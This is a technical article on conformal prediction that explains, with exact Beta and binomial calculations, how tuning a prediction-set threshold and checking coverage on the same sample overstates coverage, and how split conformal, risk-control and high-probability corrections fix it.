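# Tuning and checking a prediction-set threshold on the same data: what happens to the coverage guarantee

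## Prediction sets, thresholds and what a coverage guarantee promises

A prediction set is a set of answers that a method returns for one input instead of a single answer. It is meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability, such as 90%. An image classifier might return {melanoma, benign mole} for a photograph where it cannot tell the two apart, and only {benign mole} for an easy one. Conformal prediction, the best-known way to build such sets, goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s. It works with any predictive model, accurate or not. In its most common form, it uses a sample of labelled examples to set a threshold, a single number that determines how large the sets are.

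Someone who adjusts the threshold until the prediction sets contain the true answer for 90% of the sample cannot use that 90% as evidence about future cases. Tuning a single threshold this way reduces average coverage by only about 1/n, where n is the number of examples, and an exact correction exists. Searching over many models or settings on the same sample can reduce coverage by several percentage points or more.

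### A classifier and 100 labelled photographs

Suppose a researcher has trained a classifier to name the animal in a photograph, and has 100 correctly labelled photographs that were not used in training. The researcher wants sets of labels that contain the right label with probability at least 90%. This figure is the target coverage, 1−α, where α = 0.1 is the permitted miss rate.

Building a prediction set starts with a score that measures how badly a candidate label fits a photograph. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. If the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.62 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for grey squirrel and 0.08 for marmot, the scores are 0.38, 0.75 and 0.92. The prediction set keeps every label whose score is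 at or below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only fox squirrel, 0.8 adds grey squirrel, and 0.95 adds marmot.

Raising the threshold can add labels but never remove them, because a score at or below 0.5 is also at or below 0.8. The sets are therefore nested, which means that for every photograph, the set at threshold λ₁ is contained in the set at λ₂ whenever λ₁ ≤ λ₂.

Everything about the rule except the threshold is its structure: the model, the formula for the score, and any settings inside either. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation*, write the whole rule as

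C(x) = { y : S_φ(x, y) ≤ λ },

where φ stands for the structure and λ for the threshold. Moving λ slides the rule along one nested family of sets. Changing φ is a more drastic step, since it can alter which photographs are hard and in what order the labels enter.

A rule covers an example when the set contains the true label, which happens exactly when the true label's score is at or below the threshold. Calculating coverage therefore requires only one number from each labelled photograph, the score of its true label. Empirical coverage is the share of a given sample whose true labels fall inside their sets. With 100 photographs and no tied scores, it rises by one percentage point each time the rising threshold reaches another true label's score. True coverage is the probability that a fixed rule covers a new photograph from the same distribution. Nobody observes it directly, since that would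 take an unlimited supply of new labelled photographs. If the researcher fixes a rule before looking at a sample, its empirical coverage there equals its true coverage on average, but tuning the rule on that sample can break this equality.

### Two things a user may want

"The sets have 90% coverage" can mean two things when a sample is used to help set the threshold, because a different sample would have given a different threshold and so a different true coverage. The calibration set is the sample used to set the final threshold.

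Marginal coverage is averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case, and a marginal guarantee means that this average is at least 1−α. A high-probability guarantee applies to the single rule the user ends up with. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration data, that rule's true coverage is at least 1−α. The user chooses δ, for example 5%.

A procedure can meet the marginal guarantee but fail the high-probability one. Suppose there are only three possible calibration sets, each with probability one third, and they lead to rules with true coverage of 86%, 91% and 93%. The average is 90%, so marginal coverage meets the target. But a researcher who draws the first set has a rule that will miss 14% of new photographs for as long as it is in use. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% fails here, since a third of the calibration sets lead to a rule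 with coverage below 90%. With 100 calibration photographs and the standard procedure described below, about one calibration set in eleven gives true coverage of 86% or lower.

The high-probability guarantee doesn't imply the marginal one either. A method whose coverage was exactly 90% for 95% of calibration sets and zero for the rest would satisfy the high-probability guarantee, but its marginal coverage would be 85.5%. This is mainly a theoretical concern, because a threshold cautious enough to give the high-probability guarantee normally produces average coverage above the target.

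Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, stated both guarantees for the procedure below. The high-probability guarantee is the older idea. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, trace it to the tolerance regions of 1940s statistics, which contain a desired fraction of a population with high probability. Their paper also extends the guarantee from missed labels to other kinds of loss.

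Which guarantee matters depends on how often the user recalibrates. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that a hospital calibrates once and applies the same rule to every later patient, so a guarantee that holds on average over many possible calibration sets is of little use to it. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue, calibrated it at a 90% target on many separate small sets, and measured each rule's coverage on held-out images. Average coverage exceeded 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the rules calibrated on 10 images covered less than 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when the calibration sets reached 200 images.

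The 19% reflects the small calibration set rather than anything particular to tissue images. With 10 examples, the standard procedure uses the largest of the ten scores as its threshold, and the probability that all ten fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) reports that, on synthetic data, the marginal bounds describe the actual coverage well with 1,000 calibration points and poorly with few. The criticism seems right for a user who calibrates once on a small sample. It has less force for someone who repeatedly recalibrates on fresh data, or who is responsible for many sites with a calibration set each, because the average is close to what they will experience.

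Both guarantees also average over inputs. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A rule that always covers people in A and never covers anyone in B has 90% coverage.

### Split conformal prediction and why it works

The standard procedure for marginal coverage is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It has four steps:

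1. Fix the structure without using the calibration data.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below that threshold.

For the 100 photographs, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so k = 91 and the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If k is larger than n, there is no kth smallest score to use as the threshold, and the procedure returns every possible label. At a 90% target, this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

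Angelopoulos and Bates give a short proof, based on ranks, that marginal coverage reaches 1−α. Assume first that no two scores tie. Consider the n calibration scores together with the score of the new photograph's true label, which the researcher does not know. The n+1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution; independent draws from one distribution have this property. Because the same fixed function scores every example, the n+1 scores are also exchangeable, and all (n+1)! orderings of them are equally likely. The new score has any given rank in exactly n! of those orderings, so it takes each rank from 1 to n+1 with probability 1/(n+1).

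It remains to connect ranks with coverage. If the new score has rank k or lower among all n+1, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the set contains the true label. If its rank is k+1 or higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it, the threshold is one of them, and the set misses. Coverage thus happens exactly when the rank is at most k, and

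P(the set contains the true label) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α,

where the inequality holds because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. For the photographs this gives 91/101, or 90.1%. The n+1 in the formula for k is there because the new score takes part in the ranking: there are 101 scores to order, not 100. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1), and ties can only push it higher.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable and that the score function was built without the calibration data. It does not require an accurate model or trustworthy probabilities, but a poor model produces larger sets. If the scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. For the high-probability guarantee, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*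 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) requires the data to be independent draws from one distribution. Under exchangeability alone, the calibration scores may not reflect their true distribution even in a large sample.

An extreme case shows why the second assumption is needed. Let the score be 0 for the 100 calibration photographs with their correct labels, and 1 for every other pairing of a photograph and a label. The threshold is then 0, and empirical coverage is 100%. A new photograph gets the empty set because every label scores 1, so true coverage is zero. Real structures do not memorise a sample so completely, but if the researcher fitted or picked a structure using the calibration data, its scores on those data tend to be lower than on a new case, and the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent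 model selection*, call the resulting loss of coverage selection bias. A separate calibration split avoids this bias because the structure is chosen on other data.

The first assumption fails whenever the cases change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conformal sets with a 90% coverage target on five models that predict chronic kidney disease. On test patients from the original source, four of the five models met the target, with coverage between 91.8% and 98.4%. On patients from a different hospital database, coverage ranged from 20.6% to 24.7%. No choice of rank in step 3 protects against this, because the new scores no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. The fifth model, a logistic regression, covered only 80.3% even at the original source. The paper attributes this to the model's badly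 calibrated probabilities, but that seems inconsistent with the coverage proof, which holds for any score function. An unlucky calibration set or a small test set seems a more plausible explanation.

### Tuning to the target and citing the same sample

Suppose the researcher skips the rank formula and instead chooses the rule with the smallest sets among those that are empirically feasible. A rule is empirically feasible if it meets the coverage target on the sample used for tuning, which here means covering at least 90 of the 100 photographs. The researcher then deploys the chosen rule and reports that its sets covered 90% of 100 labelled photographs.

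When the structure is fixed and only the threshold moves, the sets are nested, so the lowest feasible threshold gives the smallest sets. That threshold is the 90th smallest score, whereas split conformal prediction would use the 91st. Wu and colleagues call the one-threshold version DirectTune and run it as a diagnostic baseline to measure the effect of leaving out the final calibration step. They note that meeting the constraint on the tuning data does not imply marginal coverage for future cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the same rule as a plug-in method, which substitutes the sample's miss rate for the unknown true rate, and they attribute the flaw to noise in that estimate.

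The wider version also lets the structure vary. In *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2022) observe that the usual conformal step is very nearly a constrained optimisation problem, that of minimising the average set size on the sample while keeping the miss rate on the sample at or below α. The match is exact only if n replaces n+1 in the rank formula, and they note in a footnote that validity needs the n+1. This optimisation problem can have more than one parameter, and they optimise many at once. Their experiments, however, use a variant that sets the threshold again on separate data.

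The weakest step in the procedure is the last one, reporting the coverage measured on the tuning sample. If no scores are tied, the 90th smallest score always covers exactly 90 of the 100 photographs, for any classifier and any distribution. A researcher would therefore report 90% whether the rule's true coverage was 86% or 93%. The split conformal threshold likewise always covers exactly 91 of the 100, but the split conformal guarantee depends on the rank argument, not on that count.

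## How far one tuned threshold falls short

When a researcher tunes only the threshold on 100 photographs, with the model and the score already fixed, the true coverage averages 89.1% across tuning samples, against a target of 90%. Coverage varies between samples by much more than this shortfall, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and the researcher cannot tell from the tuning sample where in that range a particular rule falls. The average and standard deviation come from an exact calculation that holds for any classifier if the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution.

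### Tuning picks the k-th smallest score

Bai and colleagues set out the tuning step for regression, where the prediction set is an interval around a model's prediction f(x). The interval [f(x) − t, f(x) + t] has length 2t, so the tuning problem is

minimise 2t, subject to |y − f(x)| > t for at most a share α of the n examples.

They describe this as constrained empirical risk minimisation. A risk is an expected loss, here the length of the interval or the rate of misses, and "empirical" means that an average over the sample stands in for the unknown expectation. The length grows with t and the miss rate falls with t, so the solution is the smallest t that satisfies the constraint. The intervals have to cover at least n(1−α) examples, and the number they cover is a whole number, so t is the k-th smallest error, where

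k = ⌈n(1−α)⌉.

Bai and colleagues write "largest" at this point, but their constraint gives the k-th smallest. They also note that having only one parameter is limiting, because once the researcher has fixed the coverage requirement, nothing else can be adjusted to make the sets smaller.

The same argument works for the photographs, with the score of the true label in place of the error and the average number of labels in place of the length. However, the length of an interval rises continuously with t, while the average set size changes only when the threshold reaches the score of another label. The k-th smallest score can therefore tie with thresholds just above it for the smallest average set size. These thresholds all lie below the (k+1)-th smallest score, where another true label enters its set.

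A threshold found this way always passes the coverage check, so passing provides no evidence about its true coverage. Passing would be evidence if the researcher had fixed the rule before looking at the photographs. A rule fixed in advance covers at least 90 of the 100 with probability 91% if its true coverage is 93%, but with probability only 16% if its true coverage is 86%.

### The distribution of true coverage

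The rank argument for split conformal prediction works for any rank fixed in advance, so the true coverage of the tuned rule averages k/(n+1), while its empirical coverage is always k/n. The difference is the optimism, the amount by which the tuning data overstate true coverage on average:

k/n − k/(n+1) = k/(n(n+1)) ≈ (1−α)/n.

For the 100 photographs this is 90/10,100, or 0.89 percentage points.

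When n(1−α) is a whole number, average true coverage falls short of the target by exactly this amount. Otherwise, rounding up to k reduces the shortfall. For example, with 99 photographs, 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 rounds up to 90, so true coverage averages 90/100 and there is no shortfall. Coverage measured on the sample is still higher than this average, at 90/99, or 90.9%.

To find how much true coverage varies from one tuning sample to another, let F(s) be the probability that the true label of a new photograph has a score of s or lower. The true coverage of the tuned rule is then F(S₍k₎), where S₍k₎ is the k-th smallest tuning score. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, derive its distribution by moving all the scores to a common scale, and Vovk gives the counting argument used in step 3:

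1. Replace each score Sᵢ by Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ), the share of the population with a score at or below it. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the Uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F.
2. F never decreases, so this replacement keeps the scores in order. The true coverage F(S₍k₎) is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers.
3. The k-th smallest number is at or below p exactly when at least k of the n numbers are. Each is at or below p with probability p, so the count follows a binomial distribution, and P(true coverage ≤ p) = P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k).
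4. Differentiating this probability with respect to p gives the density of true coverage. All but one of the terms cancel, which leaves

n · (n−1 choose k−1) · p^(k−1) · (1−p)^(n−k).

The last expression describes one of the n numbers landing at p, k−1 of the others landing below it, and the remaining n−k landing above it. This is the density of the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, which belongs to a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is k/(n+1), which agrees with the rank argument. Its variance is k(n+1−k)/((n+1)²(n+2)), which is close to α(1−α)/n in large samples. The result does not depend on the classifier or on how hard the photographs are.

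The result is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces it to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Wilks sorted n measurements from a continuous distribution and showed that the share of the population in the interval between two of them has a distribution that depends only on n and the two ranks. Abraham Wald extended the method to several variables in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of any shape in 1947. Vovk applied Wilks's interval to conformity scores. The interval predicts the score of the new case, and the prediction set consists of the labels whose scores fall inside it.

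The average k/(n+1) requires only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution needs more care when the data are not independent draws. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves a version for exchangeable data without ties. As the number of future cases grows, the share covered by a split conformal rule converges to a value that follows the Beta distribution for the rule's rank. Most time series are not exchangeable, because neighbouring cases resemble each other. Ramos and colleagues simulated a series of 50 scores in which each score depended on the one before, and studied coverage of the next score at a 90% target. With stronger positive dependence, the true coverage varied more and fell below 85% more often.

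### From 100 examples to 10,000

With n = 100 and α = 0.1, k is 90 and true coverage follows a Beta(90, 11) distribution, with a mean of 89.1% and a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. The tuned rule's true coverage is below the 90% target with probability P(Bin(100, 0.9) ≥ 90), or 58%, by the formula in step 3. One tuning sample in twenty gives a rule with true coverage below 83.6%.

The 58% can be explained by comparing the tuned threshold with an ideal one whose true coverage is exactly 90%. The tuned threshold is at or below the ideal one whenever at least 90 of the 100 tuning scores are. More than 90 scores are at or below it in 45% of samples, exactly 90 in 13%, and fewer than 90 in 42%. The first two cases together give the 58% chance of true coverage below 90%. Moving up one score, as split conformal prediction does, would raise true coverage above 90% only in the samples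 with exactly 90, so a 45% chance of falling below 90% would remain.

The same calculation for larger samples gives the following figures, all at a 90% target:

| Tuning examples (n) | Rank used (k) | Average true coverage | Optimism (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of true coverage below 90% | Coverage that 95% of tuned rules exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 89.11% | 0.89 | 3.08 | 58.3% | 83.6% |
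| 1,000 | 900 | 89.91% | 0.090 | 0.95 | 52.7% | 88.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 89.99% | 0.009 | 0.30 | 50.8% | 89.5% |

The average shortfall in coverage is of order 1/n, while the standard deviation of coverage is of order 1/√n. Ten times as many examples therefore reduce the shortfall by a factor of ten but the standard deviation by a factor of only about 3.2. The standard deviation is about 3.5 times the shortfall with 100 examples and 33 times the shortfall with 10,000. This is why the chance of being below target settles near one half instead of falling to zero. In a large sample, average coverage is almost exactly on target and about half of all tuned rules fall on each side of it, though any one of them is unlikely to be far away.

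For a researcher who deploys one rule, the spread is therefore a bigger risk than the optimism, except in small samples, where one rank makes a large difference. In an example from Ramos and colleagues, split conformal prediction with 30 calibration scores and a 90% target uses the 28th smallest score. True coverage then has about a 15% chance of being below 85% and about a 4% chance of being below 80%. Tuning to the target on the same 30 scores would select the 27th smallest, which raises these probabilities to 32% and 12%, according to the binomial formula.

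The loss of coverage is about 1/n at any high target, but it is more serious at higher targets because they permit fewer misses. Suppose the researcher wants 99% coverage and tunes on 100 photographs. The 99th smallest score leaves exactly one photograph uncovered, and true coverage averages 99/101, or 98.0%. The rule misses 2% of new photographs on average, twice the permitted rate, and its coverage is below target with probability 74%. At a 90% target, the same sample size raises the average miss rate only from 10% to 10.9%. The relative increase in misses is roughly (1−α)/(nα), so it depends mainly on nα, the number of misses that the target allows in the tuning sample, which is 1 at the 99% target and 10 at the 90% target.

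General bounds from learning theory suggest a larger loss than the exact calculation. For a fixed structure, Bai and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between empirical and true coverage at every threshold at once. With probability at least 1−δ, no gap exceeds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 100 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is 13.6 percentage points. The inequality holds for any choice of threshold, but that generality makes it a poor estimate of the coverage lost by tuning to the target. The exact average loss is 0.9 points, and the worst 5% of rules fall at least 6.4 points below target.

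Even a slight change in the data can lower coverage by more than this average loss. In another example, Ramos and colleagues assume the scores are the sizes of normally distributed errors, which grow after calibration. Their formula implies that a 3% increase in the errors' size lowers a 90% rule's coverage to about 89.0%, a slightly bigger drop than from tuning on 100 examples.

### Why an unbiased check becomes biased

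Empirical coverage is unbiased at every threshold fixed beforehand, but it is too high at the tuned threshold. Wu and colleagues attribute this bias to the tuned threshold's dependence on the data. The researcher stops at a threshold because the sample passes there.

The effect is easiest to see with only two thresholds. Suppose the lower one has a true coverage of exactly 90% and the upper one keeps every label. The researcher uses the lower threshold if it covers at least 90 of the 100 photographs, and otherwise uses the upper one. Across all possible samples, the lower threshold covers 90 photographs on average. But the researcher uses it only in the 58% of samples where it covers 90 or more, and in those it covers 92 on average. Samples where it covers fewer than 90, such as 82 or 87, would have balanced the high results, but in those the researcher uses the upper threshold. That threshold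 covers 100% of both the sample and the population, so its empirical coverage has no error to offset the excess.

With a continuous range of thresholds, the researcher can raise the threshold one score at a time and stop at the first value that passes the check. If the sample's scores are unusually low, the chosen threshold is too low and true coverage falls below target, while unusually high scores push it above target. These errors are of order 1/√n in each sample, but they nearly cancel across samples, leaving an average coverage loss of order 1/n.

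That remainder arises because the 100 scores divide the range from 0 to 1 into 101 gaps on the uniform scale from step 1. Tukey called these gaps statistically equivalent blocks, and each has an average length of 1/101. Ninety of them lie below the 90th smallest score, so true coverage averages 90/101. Empirical coverage is 90/100 because it divides by the number of scores, which ignores the gap above the highest score. On average, one new score in 101 falls in that gap.

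### Ties and coarse threshold grids

Scores can tie when they take only a few values. For instance, if each label's score is its position in the classifier's ranking, the threshold is the number of labels to keep. The lowest threshold that covers at least 90 photographs may then cover 94, because raising the threshold to a given score covers every photograph with that score.

Ties between scores never lower true coverage. Hulsman shows that true coverage is stochastically at least as large as the Beta distribution, meaning that for every level p, the chance that true coverage is at or below p is no greater than the Beta distribution gives. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise treat the Beta distribution as exact without ties and as a lower bound in general. This follows from breaking the ties by adding a tiny random amount to every score. The Beta distribution is then exact for a threshold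 set at the k-th smallest altered score. The original threshold includes every case tied at its value, so it covers at least as much as the altered one.

A grid of candidate thresholds has the same effect. DirectTune, the baseline that Wu and colleagues use, searches such a grid. Picking the lowest grid value that passes is equivalent to rounding each score up to the next grid value and then taking the k-th smallest, and this rounding creates ties. The selected threshold is never below the k-th smallest original score, so true coverage is never lower than without the grid. If neighbouring grid values differ by two points in true coverage, rounding up adds about one point on average, which roughly makes up the 0.9-point loss from tuning on 100 examples. It also makes the sets somewhat larger.

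This protection holds only if the researcher fixes the grid without looking at the tuning sample and the grid extends high enough for some value to pass. If the highest value covers only 85 of the 100 photographs and the researcher uses it anyway, the threshold falls below the 90th smallest score and the Beta distribution no longer provides a lower bound.

Coverage measured on the tuning sample is still unreliable when scores tie or the grid is coarse. In the example with two thresholds, true coverage averages 94.2%, well above the target, but empirical coverage averages 95.4%. The gap of 1.2 points is larger than the 0.89 points for continuous scores. The formula k/(n(n+1)) is therefore not an upper bound on the overstatement in these cases, even though true coverage is higher.

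## Correcting a single threshold on the same data

When the structure is fixed, a researcher can use one sample both to set the threshold and to support a guarantee about future coverage, as long as the threshold is somewhat higher than the one that tuning to the target would select. For the 100 photographs and a 90% target, tuning would select the 90th smallest score. A marginal guarantee requires the 91st, and a high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% requires the 96th.

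### Moving up one score

The simplest correction replaces the tuned rank ⌈n(1−α)⌉ with the split conformal rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. A researcher can keep the tuning procedure and raise the target coverage on the sample from 1−α to (1+1/n)(1−α). For a 90% target, the raised target is 90.9% with 100 photographs and 90.09% with 1,000. With 100 photographs, the correction raises average true coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%, but, as calculated earlier, the deployed rule still has a 45% chance of covering less than 90%.

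The threshold is finite only if the corrected rank is at most n, which requires at least (1−α)/α examples. The minimum is 9 examples for a 90% coverage target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At the minimum size, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and average coverage equals the target.

### Conformal risk control

Some prediction sets can be partly wrong. For example, a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut returns a set of pixels, and a natural loss is the share of the polyp's pixels that the set leaves out. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the rank correction to such losses. The loss must have a known upper limit B, never rise as the threshold rises, and always be α or lower at the highest threshold.

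Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples at threshold λ. Tuning to the target would select the lowest λ with R̂(λ) ≤ α. Conformal risk control selects the lowest λ with

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over n+1 examples if the new example incurs the worst possible loss. With n = 100, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average loss on the sample must be 0.091 or lower. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, this permits nine misses in 100, so the threshold is again the 91st score.

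The proof compares the selected threshold with one that the researcher cannot compute:

1. Suppose the researcher also knew the new example's loss at every threshold. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α.
2. The selected threshold allows for the worst case, so it is never below λ′. Since the loss never rises with the threshold, the new example's loss is no greater than it would be at λ′.
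3. λ′ depends on the n+1 examples as a group, regardless of their order. Under exchangeability the new example is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is the group's average, which is at most α.

The expectation is over both the calibration sample and the new example, so this guarantee is the counterpart of marginal coverage. In the polyp experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 images with a target loss of 10% and measured the loss on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, they exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits, although some of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of test images.

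Some recent papers describe conformal risk control as giving a stronger guarantee than it does. Wu and colleagues list it among methods that control risk with confidence 1−δ, and *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) derives a "PAC-style" guarantee from it, a learning-theory term for a guarantee that holds with high probability. The original theorem contains no δ, and the paper that presents it contrasts the result with earlier high-probability methods. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, describe it correctly: the guarantee has no failure-rate parameter, so any single calibration set may give a threshold whose risk exceeds α. The confusion probably comes from a Bayesian extension, described below, which does have such a parameter and which Wu and colleagues use in their comparisons. For ordinary coverage, as Hulsman also notes, conformal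 risk control and split conformal prediction return identical sets. If an experiment on the same calibration data finds that their sets differ in size, the difference must come from something other than conformal risk control.

When losses are graded, the worst-case allowance for the new example can be larger than necessary. Bai and Ramdas (2026) reduce this excess in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. For each possible new example, they treat each of the n+1 examples in turn as the new one and add up the resulting losses, which may total at most (n+1)α under the guarantee. They divide any unused remainder equally among the examples and lower the threshold as far as those shares allow. On an image classification task with 50 calibration examples and a 15% target, repeating this step raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the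 average set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. The method never gives a higher threshold than conformal risk control, but it needs much more computation. It cannot improve ordinary coverage for the 100 photographs, because the losses already total 10 out of a permitted 10.1 and another miss would add 1.

### Losses that can rise as the sets grow

Step 2 of the proof fails if a higher threshold can increase the loss, for example when the loss also penalises sets for being too large. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Their counterexample has m unsafe settings, each with expected loss p above α, followed by one safe setting with no loss. The procedure stops at the first setting that appears safe on the sample. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives the expected loss as p(1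 − (1−q)^m), where q is the probability that one unsafe setting appears safe by chance. For 100 examples, a 10% target and p = 20%, q is 0.23%. The expected loss is then 4.2% with 100 unsafe settings and 18.1% with 1,000.

One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one. The new loss cannot rise with the threshold, so the original proof applies, but the sets may become much larger. Aldirawi and colleagues instead keep the loss and lower the target by slightly more than B√(ln(2m)/(2n)), where m is now the total number of candidate thresholds. With 100 candidates and B = 1, the reduction is 1.8 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 17.8 points for 100 examples, which exceeds the whole 10% allowance. They also prove that the uncorrected rule's excess loss can be of order √(ln m / n), so a much smaller correction cannot work for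 every loss.

They tested both remedies on detecting objects in photographs from COCO, a public image collection, with 2,500 calibration images and a target loss of 33%. The loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for reporting more than three detections. Standard conformal risk control exceeded the target on the test images in 48% of random splits, with an average of 5.1 detections per image. Forcing the loss to be monotone cut that rate to 2% but raised the average to 12.6 detections. Lowering the target to about 29% cut the rate to 1%, with an average of 8.7 detections. The 48% does not show that the standard method failed, because its average loss was close to the target, and a guarantee on the average allows individual splits to exceed the target often. The theorem behind the lowered target also requires the last candidate threshold to have an expected loss below that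 lowered target. The measured loss at that threshold was about 32%, so the condition appears to have failed, and only the experiment supports the good result.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases the correction on stability, meaning how much the expected loss changes when the selection procedure runs without the new example. If a reference procedure that uses all n+1 examples has an expected loss of at most α−β, and leaving one example out adds at most β on average, the expected loss is at most α. For monotone losses, β is zero, which gives the original theorem. For general bounded losses on a grid, β is about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For smooth losses whose average crosses the target steeply and does not come close to it again, β is of order 1/n. The approach also works for several parameters at once, but users often have to estimate β from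 data, which makes the guarantee approximate.

### A high-probability guarantee from the binomial distribution

If the scores are independent draws without ties, using the k-th smallest score as the threshold gives true coverage below 1−α with probability P(Bin(n, 1−α) ≥ k), by the formula derived earlier. Choosing the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ guarantees coverage of at least 1−α with probability at least 1−δ.

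With 100 photographs and a 90% target, the probability that true coverage falls below the target is 5.8% for the 95th score and 2.4% for the 96th. A δ of 5% therefore requires the 96th. True coverage then averages 95.0%, so the rule misses about half as many labels as the target permits. The extra coverage is smaller in larger samples because true coverage varies less. With 1,000 examples, the procedure uses the 916th score and true coverage averages 91.5%. With 10,000, it uses the 9,050th and the average is 90.5%.

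The minimum sample size is also larger than for the marginal guarantee. Even a threshold set at the highest score misses the coverage target with probability (1−α)ⁿ, which must be at most δ. For δ = 5%, this requires 29 examples at a 90% target, 59 at 95% and 299 at 99%.

This is the classical tolerance region applied to scores, though newer papers use other names for it. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) calls it the Small-Sample Beta Correction and adds a version for the share covered among the next m cases. That version is useful when the rule will be judged on a limited batch, where coverage can fall below 90% by chance even if true coverage is higher.

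For losses other than a simple miss, Bates and colleagues use a more general procedure and call the resulting sets risk-controlling prediction sets. At each threshold they compute an upper confidence bound on the true risk, a value that the risk exceeds with probability at most δ. They then choose the lowest threshold such that the bound is below α at that threshold and at every higher one. They recommend the exact binomial bound for ordinary coverage. Five misses among 100 photographs give a bound of 10.2%, which is too high, and four give 8.9%. The procedure therefore permits four misses and selects the 96th score again.

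Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss on the sample. For 100 photographs and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.122. This exceeds α = 0.1, so even a threshold with no misses on the sample would fail, and the procedure has to return every label. A finite threshold at this target requires at least 150 examples. With 1,000 examples, the procedure selects the 939th score, while the exact calculation selects the 916th.

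Hoeffding's margin is so large because it allows for the greatest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, 0.25. A miss that occurs 10% of the time has a variance of only 0.09. Bates and colleagues include the simple version of the bound as an illustration and do not recommend it. For graded losses they prefer a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that adapts to the variance of the losses.

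### Why the number of thresholds does not matter

The procedure may examine thousands of thresholds, and each confidence bound can fail with probability δ. The usual precaution is a union bound, which divides δ by the number of candidates so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1−δ. With δ = 5% and 100 candidate thresholds, each bound's failure probability would be 0.05%, and the exact binomial calculation would require the 99th score instead of the 96th.

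Nested sets make this unnecessary. Bates and colleagues' proof uses λ*, the lowest threshold whose true risk is at most α. If the risk is continuous, it equals α at λ*. If the procedure selects a threshold with risk above α, that threshold must be below λ*, because risk never rises with the threshold. The procedure selects a threshold only if the bounds at all higher thresholds are below α, so the bound at λ* must be below α. That bound is then lower than the true risk at λ*, which happens with probability at most δ.

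Every possible failure therefore requires the bound to be wrong at λ*. The population distribution determines λ*, so the search cannot affect it, and the researcher does not need to know its value. The argument fails if the true risk can both rise and fall as λ increases, because unsafe settings may then lie above a safe one and each may pass by luck, as in the counterexample with 1,000 settings. It also fails for a search over structures, which have no common order from higher to lower risk.

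### Bayesian quadrature

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives both kinds of guarantee from one calculation. Quadrature means numerical integration. Plotting all the losses in the population from smallest to largest over the interval from 0 to 1 would give a curve, and the area under it would be the expected loss. The calibration sample provides n heights on this curve, but not their exact positions along the interval.

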